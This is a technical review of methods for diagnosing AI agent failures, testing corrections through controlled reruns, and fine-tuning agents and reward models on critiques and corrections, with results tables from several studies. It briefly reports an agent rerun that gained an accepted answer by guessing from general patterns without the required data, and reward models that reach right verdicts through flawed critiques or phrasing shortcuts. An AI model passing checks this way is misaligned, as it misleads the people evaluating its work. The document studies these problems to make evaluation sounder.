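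The team should store the original annotations next to the final one, with a sentence on what resolved the disagreement. Agreement after discussion is close to 100% by design, so only the originals show how reliable the annotators were. They also show which rules the annotators disagreed on.

Some disagreements come from a gap in the guideline. If A labels the promise at step 3 and B labels the tool call at step 4 because she doesn't count a promise as an action, both have read the run correctly. Settling only this run would leave the next pair of annotators with the same problem, so the team should add a rule and apply it to the records it has already finished. Malformed tool calls also need a rule. It is better to label the model's output, because the mistake arises there, but the opposite rule would still be better than none.

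### Keeping disagreements

A team should keep a disagreement when neither the run nor the guideline can settle it. A and B would have such a disagreement if the line of reasoning in step 3 were missing. If the team picked one cause, it would record a guess as a finding. It should keep the label, on which A and B agree, and store the two causes as alternatives so that a developer can test both repairs.

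Two annotators who disagree may also both be right, when the run has two independent root causes. Hu and colleagues avoided this in their test runs by having experts repair unrelated earlier mistakes, so only one root cause remained. A team that reviews failures from real use can't rewrite them this way, so it should keep both annotations.

Other disagreements are about what people value, which may explain the low agreement on plans for undoing harm. Checking the run can't resolve these disagreements, so unless the guideline settles the question, the dataset should record how many people preferred each plan.

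A split vote between two annotators can't distinguish a controversial case from a fairly clear one. Even if 90% of people prefer the same plan, two people chosen at random will disagree 18% of the time. It makes sense to start with two annotators, check whether the run or the guideline settles any disagreement, and ask five or more additional people only about the cases that remain.

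## Testing a correction by running the agent again

Running an agent again tests a correction more directly than a second annotator's opinion can. A team restores the state from before the error, adds the diagnosis and correction to the agent's prompt, and reruns the agent.

### The procedure

For the airline run, the test would go like this:

1. Restore the state just before step 3. The customer still has her Friday booking, and the conversation ends with the tool result that lists her fare.
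2. Check the restored state. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, repeat every recorded action and continue only if every tool result matches the original exactly.
3. Add the diagnosis and the correction to the prompt.
4. Set a limit on the number of further steps.
5. Let the agent continue on its own, then apply the task's usual test.
6. Repeat the run from the same state, with the same history and the same limit, but without the diagnosis and the correction.

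The last item matters because agents behave differently from run to run, so a second attempt may succeed without help. Wang, Xie and Huo repaired 30 coding runs by editing but did not compare them with unaided second attempts.

Zhang and colleagues tested corrections for desktop agents by comparing two prompts. The first lists the earlier actions with any error messages, names the root-cause step and its category, and gives the evidence under "Failed pattern to avoid" and the correction under "Do instead". The second contains the same list of actions and a note that no repair advice is available.

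### Results for 144 failed desktop runs

The team ran two experiments on the same 144 failures of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first, the agent restarted one step before the error. In the second, it continued from step 51, after the original run had used up its 50 steps, so it had to work with whatever the failed attempt left behind. The table shows how many tasks it then completed.

| What the agent received | Restart before the error | Continue after the failure |
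|---|---|---|
| History only | 20 (13.89%) | 18 (12.50%) |
| History and a request to diagnose itself | 22 (15.28%) | 20 (13.89%) |
| Machine diagnosis | 41 (28.47%) | 31 (21.53%) |
| Machine diagnosis and notes from earlier failures | 43 (29.86%) | 37 (25.69%) |
| Human diagnosis | 46 (31.94%) | 42 (29.17%) |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the machine diagnoses, and the human ones came from annotators who could see a machine's proposal.

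Asking the agent to diagnose its own failure led to only two more successful runs in each experiment. A diagnosis from outside roughly doubled the number of completed tasks when the agent restarted from a point before the error. When the agent instead continued after the failure, the human diagnosis more than doubled the number.

The human diagnosis led the machine diagnosis by 5 runs in the first experiment and 11 in the second. Treating the groups as independent gives 95% intervals for the lead of about −7 to +14 percentage points in the first experiment and −2 to +18 in the second. Comparing the two diagnoses case by case would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report the results that way. These experiments don't establish that the human diagnoses are better, though they may well be.

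### What else differed between the conditions

Zhang and colleagues call the first experiment a comparison of packages because the conditions differed in more than the diagnosis. With the machine diagnosis alone, the agent restarted at the step the machine had chosen, which often differed from the step people had labeled. In all the other conditions, it restarted at the human-labeled step, so even the history-only runs benefited from a human judgement about where to restart. Every run in the second experiment continued from the same point, so its 11-run lead is the better comparison of human and machine diagnoses.

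In both experiments, the runs with an outside diagnosis also had a program that described the screen after each action, listed the visible text and predicted where the agent should click, while the other runs did not. This help should be most useful for failures caused by misreading the screen or by clicking and typing in the wrong way, to which people had attributed 36 of the 144 failures. Some of the gain may therefore come from the program rather than the diagnosis.

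Nineteen of the 144 tasks were deliberately impossible, so a diagnosis that includes this fact gives the agent the answer. Another ten failures came from defective tasks or tests, which correcting the agent's behavior may not fix. The paper doesn't break down the repairs by type of failure, so readers can't tell how much these 29 cases affect the totals. A new experiment should report them separately.

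Task completion is also an imprecise measure of whether a correction works, because an agent can fix the original error and then make a new one. Zhang and colleagues had a judge check whether each new run still contained the original error. When the agent was given the human diagnosis and restarted before the error, it fixed the error in 75 runs but completed only 46 tasks, so at least 29 runs failed despite the fix. With only the history, it fixed the error in 31 runs and completed 20 tasks.

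According to the paper, 46 of the 75 repaired runs contained a new critical error and 29 did not. These two numbers are probably swapped. A run with a new critical error should not complete its task, but in nine of the ten rows of results, the number of runs reported to contain one equals the number of completed tasks.

In the other 69 runs, the agent did not fix the original error even though the prompt described it. One possible reason is that agents gradually stop following advice. *AgentTether* (2026) tracked 173 reruns in which the agent had received a diagnosis and found that the agent followed the diagnosis less closely as the run went on. A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that the correction was wrong. A team should record whether the agent carried out the correction, whether the old error came back and whether the task succeeded.

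### Allowing for luck

Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts without help. A useless correction tested once will still appear to work 30% of the time. If a team runs the agent five times with that correction, the chance of four or more successes is only 3%.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much outcomes vary by chance. They repeated 54 successful web runs three times each with the same settings, and in 39 of the 54 cases at least one repeat failed. They also tried to repair 536 failed runs, allowing up to three complete attempts per case. Starting again without any advice repaired 37 of them. Advice based only on the final answer did no better. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer repaired 23, and feedback from a separate critic model repaired 20.

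A rerun can also produce an accepted answer without repairing the original error. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. Neither the original run nor the reruns obtained the weather data. In an unguided rerun, the agents gave an answer of 30% based on general historical patterns, and the test accepted it.

Canale and Soulis deal with luck by giving each correction a placebo. They work with failures in a simulated back office for an online shop. A model reads the failed run, chooses a step and proposes one action to replace the original. The program executes that action and lets the agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's original action at the same step and lets the agent continue five times from there. If ρ is the effect of a correction, then

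ρ = (successes with the correction − successes with the original action) / 5.

The placebo has to start at the same step as the correction because the starting point affects the result. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when the program replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, but only 3.5% of the time when it replayed the first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. Part of this gap arises because Canale and Soulis had kept only failures with a low success rate at the first irreversible action.

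A placebo can also distinguish harmful corrections from those that merely have no effect. In one run, the agent had to pay a customer compensation and email her, but the email was missing or incomplete. Nine of 13 models replaced the email at step 43, after which the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one under the placebo. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times under the placebo, which kept its original action at that step.

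Running the agent again with a correction tests whether the correction works, but it doesn't identify where the failure began. In the airline run, the root cause is at step 3, but a correction at step 4 could also succeed.

Repeated runs reduce some of the uncertainty in an average over many cases, but not all of it. If a team tests n cases with k pairs of runs each, the standard error of the average effect is

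√((v_cases + v_runs / k) / n),

where v_cases is how much the true effect varies between cases and v_runs is the random variation of a single pair. More repeats shrink only the second term. To find out whether one correction works, a team should repeat that case. To find out whether corrections work in general, it needs more cases.

Canale and Soulis estimate that they would need about 84 cases, with five continuations each, to detect a 10-point difference between two models with 80% probability. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so confirming the 3.5-point human lead from Zhang and colleagues' first experiment would take about 700 cases if the results varied as much.

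The test is harder to apply to stronger agents because fewer of their failures are repeatable. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which solved 92% of one group of tasks on the first attempt. In 210 attempts, they found only three failures that recurred in at least one of two further attempts. When the agent restarted from these three, it succeeded 60% to 80% of the time without any correction, which makes retrying such an agent a serious alternative to writing a diagnosis.

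### When a team cannot restore the state

A test environment can usually go back to an earlier state, but a live booking system or a real customer can't. Rerunning the agent on the live system could change a real booking or send a second email, so a team that reviews real use should rebuild the case with a copy of the database and a simulated customer.

A team that has only logs may still be able to recreate the beginning of the run. Luan and colleagues restart the agents, intercept each call to a model or tool, and return the recorded result as long as the call matches the recorded one. At the chosen step, they switch to live calls. Replaying the beginning reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% when the agents started from scratch.

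The method works only if the team can also reset or isolate everything outside the agent that affects the run. Luan and colleagues describe a case in which Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because of a rate limit. Recorded results also don't recreate files or database entries that the agent needs later.

Another option is to build new tasks that could trigger the same error. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this for errors already diagnosed. For example, if an agent computed a result but did not save the file it had to deliver, *ProbeAgent* generates other tasks that require computing a result and delivering a file. It validates each new task, then checks whether the same agent repeats the error. A team could run such tasks with and without a correction to test whether the correction helps in similar cases, but this would not show whether it would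 have fixed the original run.

### Separating the label, the rationale and the correction

Zhang and colleagues gave their agent the step, category, evidence and correction together, so we can't tell from their results which of these helped. *AgentDebug* reports a 26% relative improvement in task success across household, research and shopping tasks, but it too combines finding the error with corrective feedback. A model wrote the diagnoses in both studies, except in the condition where Zhang and colleagues used diagnoses written by people.

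In a test by Luan and colleagues, a single intervention repaired 108 of the 536 failures when a model detected a suspicious step and gave advice based on the type of error. Intervening at a random step without that evidence repaired only 20. This comparison comes closer to isolating one part of the correction, but the step and the advice changed together, so the gain could come from either.

Canale and Soulis provide the clearest evidence about corrections alone. Their program discards the free text and executes only the replacement action, so the agent receives no explanation. Corrections from 13 models still raised the success rate by 32 to 51 points over the placebo. This evidence is limited to model-written corrections for failures chosen to be repeatable. The program also carried out the corrections itself, whereas an agent that only reads a correction might ignore it.

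A better experiment would give the same agent different parts of the same record. For the airline run, the conditions could look like this:

| Condition | Text added to the history |
|---|---|
| A. No diagnosis | Review the history before you continue. |
| B. Label | Step 3 was a policy violation. |
| C. Label and rationale | Step 3 was a policy violation. You took the 24-hour cancellation rule for a rule about changes. |
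| D. Label and correction | Step 3 was a policy violation. Refuse the change and offer to cancel and rebook at the current price. |
| E. All three | The label, the rationale and the correction |
| F. Mismatched record | The same label, with a rationale and a correction from a different policy violation |

Every run should start from the same step, with the same tools and step limit. Condition F tests whether the agent benefits from the specific advice or from a longer prompt that tells it to be careful.

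Comparing B with C shows how much a rationale adds to a label, and comparing D with E shows how much it adds once the agent has the correction. The two effects could differ. For example, if the agent succeeded in 20% of runs under B, 30% under C, 40% under D and 42% under E, the rationale would add 10 percentage points without a correction but only 2 with one. A team that already collects corrections should use the 2-point gain to decide whether to collect rationales too.

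The texts need careful editing because a rationale often reveals the correction. A reader who learns that the 24-hour rule covers only cancellations may well think of cancelling and rebooking. The team could ask a few people to guess the correction from the rationale alone and report how often they succeed. At first, the team can present the evidence together with the rationale. If the rationale proves useful, a further condition could test the evidence separately.

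If the team also wants to compare human and machine explanations, annotators should write their records without seeing a machine's proposal. The team should then restart the agent from the same step with each version, so that the effect of a different restart point isn't mistaken for a difference in the quality of the text.

With 100 cases, six conditions and five runs each, the experiment needs 3,000 runs. At roughly 300,000 input tokens (units of text) per run, as in Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, that is about 900 million tokens. Dropping conditions A and F would cut the runs and tokens by a third and still separate the effect of the rationale from that of the correction, but the experiment would no longer show whether the label helps or whether any plausible advice would have worked as well.

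Restarting just before the error probably favors the correction, since the correction tells the agent exactly what to do next, so the team should repeat the comparison on new tasks where the agent could make the same error. For example, if another customer asks to change a basic economy flight after the 24 hours have passed, the agent can no longer offer a free cancellation, but the distinction between cancelling and changing still applies.

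## Training agents on explanations and corrections

A diagnosis in the prompt helps an agent only on the current run. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples, changes the model, so the agent can do better on new tasks without seeing any annotation. Developers have long used corrections as training examples. Using explanations is newer, and the evidence for agents comes from explanations written by models.

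### Why training starts from the learner's own mistakes

The simplest way to train an agent is to have it imitate an expert's successful runs. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why this can fail in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An expert makes few mistakes, so the runs seldom show how to recover from one. When the learner makes a mistake, it reaches a situation it has never seen, where it is more likely to make another.

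Suppose a learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations an expert reaches, and each bad step adds at most 1 to its loss. Over T steps, the extra loss can be as high as T²ε. For 36 steps and an error rate of 1%, that is about 13, compared with 0.36 if mistakes did not lead to further mistakes.

Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's actions in the situations the learner reaches:

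1. Record the expert doing the task, and train the learner to imitate her.
2. Let the learner act, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to all the earlier data, train again and return to item 2.

With DAgger, the extra cost grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert then takes over. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. If the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. A company whose agent issues refunds or sends emails therefore still needs checks that block bad actions, however well it trains the agent.

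Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a person supplied the correct steering for each image. Training on more laps she drove herself did not help, because those laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 images each. Her corrections were steering values without any explanation.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the method to coding agents, with a larger model as the expert. At each turn, they ran either the expert's or the learner's action, chosen at random, and they chose the expert's less often as training went on. This helped a weak learner make progress in its early runs. The learner trained on the expert's action either way. On 466 real bug-fixing tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the smaller of two learners solved 27.3%, compared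 with 22.9% after imitating the expert's successful runs. The larger one solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%. With this many tasks, a difference of a few points could be due to chance, but DAgger did better at both sizes.

With this procedure, human annotators would have to write an action for every step, including the many that the agent got right. Asking for corrections only where the agent went wrong would take less work.

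### How CAFT builds its training examples

*Beyond Corrected Actions* uses this cheaper approach and also asks the expert for an explanation. In its method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), the student model first attempts each training task 16 times. An expert model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, then reviews every step. For each wrong step, it writes one sentence about what was wrong, followed by the exact action the agent should have taken.

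Each step becomes a separate training example. If the step was right, the student learns to repeat its own action. If it was wrong, the wrong action stays in the context, followed by a message that a coach has flagged it. The student then learns to write the critique and the corrected action. The critique is in the first person, as if the agent were reviewing its own step.

To separate the effects of explanation and correction, the team trained four versions from the same runs and the same expert annotations. Applied to the invented airline run, the versions would look like this:

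| Version | What the student reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Action distillation | The run up to step 2 | "I can't change a basic economy ticket, but I can cancel it for a full refund and book Saturday at today's price." |
| Correction only | The run including the promise in step 3, and the coach's flag | "I can't change a basic economy ticket, but I can cancel it for a full refund and book Saturday at today's price." |
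| Critique only | The run including the promise in step 3, and the coach's flag | "I took the 24-hour rule for cancellations for a rule about changes." |
| Full CAFT | The run including the promise in step 3, and the coach's flag | The critique, followed by the message to the customer |

Training raises the probability that the student assigns to the target text. If q is the context, y the target and y_j its j-th token, training minimizes

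L = −Σ w(q, y) · Σ_j log p(y_j | q, y_1, …, y_(j−1)).

The outer sum runs over all examples. The weight w is 1 for wrong steps and 0.1 for correct ones, because correct steps are far more common and would otherwise dominate the sum. When the team raised the weight of correct steps to 0.5 on two of the student models, task success fell by 7.2 and 5.6 percentage points. Leaving out correct steps lowered task success by 7.1 points for one of the two models, because it got worse at ordinary turns. This is another reason to record which steps an annotator reviewed and found correct.

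During testing, the student gets no coach, no critique and no request to review itself.

### Results for four models

The team tested four student models on two benchmarks. One consists of 60 airline and retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*. The other consists of 100 test tasks from WebShop, a simulated online store in which the agent must find and buy an item that matches a description. Each model attempted each task 16 times. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

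| Student model | Benchmark | Before training | Action distillation | Correction only | Critique only | Full CAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | *τ²-Bench* | 24.5 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | WebShop | 43.1 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | *τ²-Bench* | 42.4 | 49.7 | 49.3 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | WebShop | 42.1 | 59.2 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | *τ²-Bench* | 47.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
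| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | WebShop | 24.3 | 31.6 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | *τ²-Bench* | 65.1 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | WebShop | 53.1 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 60.4 | 61.0 |

The differences between columns show what each ingredient contributes, in percentage points:

| Comparison | Mean | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action distillation over no training | 8.4 | 7.3 | 1.6 to 17.1 |
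| Correction only over action distillation | 1.3 | 0.7 | −1.7 to 5.5 |
| Critique only over correction only | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 17.7 |
| Full CAFT over critique only | 2.1 | 2.1 | −1.1 to 5.0 |
| Full CAFT over correction only | 7.1 | 3.9 | 2.4 to 21.8 |

Training on corrected actions alone helped a good deal. Including the original mistake as well made almost no difference for the Gemma models, but it added 5.5 points for Nemotron on both benchmarks.

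Critiques beat corrections in all eight settings, by an average of 5.0 points. That average overstates the typical gain because the gain for Nemotron on WebShop was 17.7 points. Without that setting, the average is 3.1.

The last row shows how much a team that already collects corrections gains by adding critiques. A team that already has explanations gains less from adding corrections, about 2 points.

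An explanation teaches an agent more than the right action does, possibly because the explanation still holds for later customers who need a different action. The experiment doesn't test whether this is the reason.

The team also compared CAFT with training students to imitate the expert's whole runs. On WebShop, imitation left the three smaller students worse than before training, with success rates of 15% to 19%, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. This looks like the failure Ross and colleagues described, but it isn't typical, since imitation roughly doubled or tripled the success rates of the coding agents trained by Li, Qiang and colleagues. On *τ²-Bench*, imitation slightly beat CAFT for two of the three students. For those two, an equal mix of expert runs and CAFT examples did better than either alone.

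CAFT may also prepare a model for reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from its own successes and failures. After reinforcement learning, Nemotron scored about 5 points higher on held-out *τ²-Bench* tasks when it had started from CAFT rather than from the untrained model or from imitation. This test covered only one model and one benchmark.

### Other explanations for the gain

The researchers did not control for the length of the target text. Their formula sums the loss over all tokens, so longer targets count for more. If a student has nine correct steps and one wrong one, each with a 50-token action, the wrong step accounts for 53% of the weighted tokens. Adding a 30-token critique raises that step's share to 64%. The experiments with different weights for correct steps show that this balance can matter.

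Length is a more plausible explanation for the advantage of critiques over corrections on WebShop, where an action is a single search or click and even a one-sentence critique is usually longer. On τ²-Bench, a message to a customer can easily be as long as the critique, but critiques still beat corrections by 3.4 points on average.

In WebShop, the students were instructed to reason before each action, but the expert's corrections contained only the action. Training on these corrections may have taught students to skip the reasoning, which would make corrections look less useful than they are.

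It is also unclear whether the critique-only version left out the correction. According to the main text, it did. But the expert wrote the critique and the correction as one passage, and the appendix describes the critique as the whole passage and the correction as the part after the word "Instead". If that part stayed in, the critique-only students also learned the corrected action, and comparing them with the correction-only students would show what an explanation adds to a correction, not which of the two is better.

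The smaller gaps could be due to chance. Each figure comes from 960 attempts on *τ²-Bench* or 1,600 on WebShop, so random variation between attempts alone gives the difference between two figures a standard error of up to 2.3 points on *τ²-Bench* and 1.8 on WebShop. Training the same model again could add more variation, and the table has no error bars. Winning in all eight settings is still unlikely to be luck, although the settings aren't fully independent because they share tasks and an expert.

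To rule out length and format as explanations, a team could add a version with mismatched critiques of similar length. This is the same control as the mismatched records proposed for reruns.

### What the expert needs to know

On *τ²-Bench*, the expert had privileged information: the reference actions, the criteria for success and the customer's hidden instructions. When the expert lacked this information, the three smaller students scored 7.5 points lower on average after full CAFT. Shortening the expert's detailed instructions to a few plain questions lowered scores by only 2.7 points, as long as the expert kept the privileged information.

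The loss cancelled the benefit of the critiques. Full CAFT with an uninformed expert averaged 45.5% across the three students, about the same as the 45.9% for action distillation with an informed expert. An uninformed expert may flag the wrong steps, propose the wrong actions and write poor explanations, so the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the loss.

An expert with privileged information faces the same hindsight problem as human annotators who write corrections. The WebShop instructions therefore require the expert to justify its verdict using only what the agent could see.

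Coding agents may need less help of this kind. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt a task, explain its own attempt and train only on the explanation. A small model solved 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified before training and 49.2% after 20 rounds. Showing the agent the final test results when it wrote its explanations made no difference. Light and colleagues suggest that the tests the agent ran during its attempt already provided enough evidence. The airline agent has no such tests, and its customer gets the flight she asked for and has no reason to complain, so nothing in the run exposes the mistake.

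### What training on explanations changes

Light and colleagues also tested how explanations affect actions the agent never directly trains on. They took a fixed set of old runs, had another model label each turn as correct or incorrect, and measured whether training made each turn more likely. After ten rounds, 32% of the correct turns and 21% of the incorrect ones had become more likely. With a common form of reinforcement learning that rewards or penalizes whole attempts, the figures were 44% and 45%. Explanations therefore seem to help the model distinguish good steps from bad ones, although nobody independently checked the other model's labels.

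The content of the explanations also affected the agent's behavior. When the team asked the agent to explain how it could have solved a task more directly, its later attempts took 13% fewer turns.

In another test, the team doubled the weight of either corrections or evidence in the explanations, trained the agent for one round and tested it on 64 problems from the training set. The agent's success rate was 54.4% with extra weight on corrections and 54.2% with extra weight on evidence, compared with 50.6% when all passages counted equally. These results modestly support asking annotators for both, since the test covered only one round of training and used familiar problems.

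Explanations could be especially useful for tasks that an agent never solves, because reinforcement learning from success and failure has no successes to compare with the failures. Light and colleagues trained separate models on individual tasks that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. Success rates reached 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. But a model that fails 64 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 4.6%, so these results don't show that the trained models learned anything new. On a third task, which the original model had solved twice in 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 12%, which is more convincing evidence of learning.

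### Where explanations added little

Light and colleagues also trained their coding agent on critiques by a separate teacher model. It then solved 46.0% of 500 tasks, up from 44.2%. When trained to imitate its own runs, including the failed ones, it solved 47.0%. The two methods differ by only five tasks, so neither is clearly better, and the teacher's explanations showed no advantage over training without explanations.

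Light and colleagues suspect that a model learns better from its own current explanations than from those from another source. When a frozen copy of the original model wrote the explanations, the score fell from 49.2% to 47.4%. But it was 48.0% when the frozen copy produced both the attempts and the explanations, so the pattern isn't clear. Another possible reason is that the teacher commented on whole attempts, while the CAFT expert commented on one step at a time and also supplied a corrected action.

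Self-written critiques also have limits. In the CAFT experiments, Gemma 4 31B was both expert and student in two of the eight settings, and it had privileged information only as the expert. Its success rate on *τ²-Bench* rose from 65.1% to 69.4% after a first round of training, then fell to 65.4% after a second round with new runs and new critiques. Nemotron also lost 1.5 points on *τ²-Bench* in its second round, but all four students improved further on WebShop.

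*CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used explanations as context instead of as targets. A model trained to judge actions commented on each step before it took effect, and the agent revised any action the model rejected. The agent was then trained on the successful runs, with the comments left in the history. Across two model sizes and four kinds of customer service, agents trained this way succeeded in a single attempt about as often as agents trained on ordinary successful runs (an average difference of 0.3 points). They were somewhat more consistent, succeeding in all four attempts 2.6 points more often.

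Even this gain is uncertain, since two of the four test sets have only 18 and 20 tasks. The agents trained only on retail tasks, and training with the comments lowered the smaller agent's success rate on airline tasks from 32.5% to 19.0%. Training on ordinary successful runs lowered it further, to 13.5%.

### Evidence from mathematics

The idea of training agents on explained mistakes came from work on mathematics, where a model writes a single answer and no tool or customer responds. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's GPT-4 found the faulty step in a solution, explained the error and corrected it. Adding these examples to a training set of ordinary worked solutions improved several models. Each example combined an explanation with a correction, so the overall gain can't be attributed to either one alone.

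*Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trained models on GPT-4o's critiques of flawed answers and reports that they scored 4% to 10% higher on six mathematics benchmarks than models trained to imitate correct answers. Light and colleagues adapted this method for a coding agent, which gained only 1.8 points, so a good result in mathematics doesn't guarantee one for agents.

The mathematics studies also differ on who should write the critiques. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026), critiques by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 worked better than the student's own. On 30 competition problems, both versions of the student got 7 right at first. After one revision, the student trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques had 12 right, and the one trained on its own had 10. A difference of two problems is weak evidence, and in this test the two versions differed only in how well they revised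 their answers.

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) returned to the situations an expert reaches, training agents to explain why the expert's action is better than an alternative and then to take that action. This avoids the need to review failed runs, but the explanations cover fewer of the situations that the agent's own mistakes lead to.

### Training on human annotations

None of these studies trained a language-model agent on explanations written by people. Human explanations could be more accurate than model-written ones, especially where the annotator knows the work better than any available model. They could also be less consistent in style or harder for a model to learn from. The results for model-written critiques can't show whether training on human explanations would work better.

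The most obvious obstacle to using human reviewers is time. The WebShop training set alone consisted of 1,600 runs for each student, and the expert model reviewed every step. At 20 minutes per run, people would need more than 500 hours to do the same. They would also have to repeat much of the work for each new agent, because agents make different mistakes.

A more realistic plan is to have people supply the information the expert model lacks. They could write down the correct outcome of each task, the rules that decide it and the acceptable actions. A model could then use these notes to explain the errors in many runs of the same task. Privileged information mattered more than detailed instructions in the CAFT experiments, so writing this information down is probably a better use of an annotator's time than polishing prompts.

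To turn existing human records into training examples, a team has to rewrite the rationales in the first person and remove any facts the agent could not have known. If a record gives a strategy but no exact message or tool call, the team can use the rationale alone, as in the critique-only version.

The team should annotate the same few hundred errors twice, once with people and once with a model, before paying for thousands of records. It can then train one copy of the agent on each set, with the same labeled steps, corrected actions and explanation length in both. It should also repeat each training run several times, because the difference between the two agents is probably only a few points.

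## Training reward models on rationales and corrections

A team can use its annotations to train a reward model that scores the agent's actions, instead of training the agent directly on them. The team can then pick the highest-scoring of several actions the agent proposes, drop bad steps from training data, or use the scores in reinforcement learning.

*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output a number, from generative reward models, which write a critique. Corrections suit scalar models because a correction and the action it replaces form a pair that the model can learn to rank. Rationales show what a critique should contain, so they suit generative models.

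### Preference pairs from corrections

In the airline run, the two actions share the same context, which is the policy, the conversation and the tool result from step 2. The preferred action is the message that refuses the change and offers to cancel and rebook, and the rejected action is the agent's promise.

The model gives each action a score, r_c for the correction and r_a for the agent's action. Training minimizes the loss

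L = −log σ(r_c − r_a), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Suppose the model scores the correction 1.2 and the promise 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, so the loss is about 0.37. With equal scores the loss would be 0.69, and with the two scores swapped it would be 1.17.

Only the difference between the two scores affects the loss. Scores of 6.2 and 5.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a score of 1.2 doesn't show that an action is acceptable. A developer who wants to block every action below some score has to choose that cutoff using steps that people have labeled right or wrong.

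Because people wrote the preferred actions and a model wrote the rejected ones, the main risk is that the reward model learns to recognize human phrasing. It can reach a low loss on such pairs this way without learning anything about fares, but recognizing human phrasing won't help it rank two messages by the same agent. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with chat replies. A preference label doesn't record which quality decided the comparison, so if most preferred replies are detailed or polite, the model may reward detail and politeness everywhere.

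A team can detect the shortcut by hiding the task context and having the model rank the two actions without it. Without the fare and the policy, nobody can tell whether the promise was right, so the model should pick the correction about half the time. If it picks the correction in 85% of pairs without the context and 90% with it, most of its success probably comes from the wording. Some errors, such as a malformed tool call, are visible without context, so a person should rank the same pairs without it for comparison.

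A stricter test keeps the two messages but changes the context. If the tool result lists a flexible ticket, the agent should promise the change rather than refuse it, so a reward model that applies the policy should reverse its ranking. These reversed pairs are also useful for training, because a model that always prefers human phrasing gets half the pairs wrong when each appears in both versions.

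The team can also reduce the difference in style before training. It can have one model rewrite both messages and check that their meaning hasn't changed, or ask annotators to edit the agent's message instead of writing a new one.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) uses similar pairs to train the agent itself. The agent sees an expert's action and an alternative sampled from its initial version, in random order, and earns a reward for choosing the expert's. Agents given this training first did better on three benchmarks than comparable agents without it. The method drops alternatives identical to the expert's action, but a different action could still be just as good. A pair built from a correction doesn't have this problem, because an annotator has judged the agent's action to be wrong.

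### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

A generative reward model compares two responses in writing and then names the better one. Training the model to imitate human rationales is the simplest way to use them, but it doesn't work reliably. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, trained two models on 12,000 human critiques of chat replies. Imitation lowered one model's average score on seven benchmarks from 62.9 to 61.4 and raised the other's from 63.1 to 65.2. When reinforcement learning rewarded the models for giving the same reasons as the critiques, they reached 65.9 and 66.6.

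Developers more often reward only the verdict. The model writes several critiques, each ending in a verdict, and receives a reward for each verdict that matches the human label. With two possible verdicts, a random guess is right half the time, so training also reinforces bad critiques that happen to end in the right verdict.

Wang, Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3, a collection of human feedback on chat replies, to measure how often right verdicts come with bad critiques. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered written feedback and edits, roughly the chat counterparts of rationales and corrections. They trained one model to give feedback on a draft and another to edit the draft based on that feedback. Studies of reward models use the collection's preference data, in which each example contains a request, two replies, a label for the better reply and a written explanation.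 The requests cover general conversation, coding, science and several languages. All the results on human critiques in this section come from chat replies, so they don't show how well the methods work on agent runs.

When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right reply, its critique was flawed in 26.10% of cases, compared with 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for a reward model with 7 billion parameters. Correct choices with flawed critiques were rare on math problems, where a wrong method seldom leads to the right answer. In one example, a reward model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and preferred one for its structure. The human had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

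A critique counted as flawed if it overlapped too little with the human one. Critiques that found a different but real fault could therefore be counted as flawed, so the percentages may be too high.

### Turning a human critique into a reward

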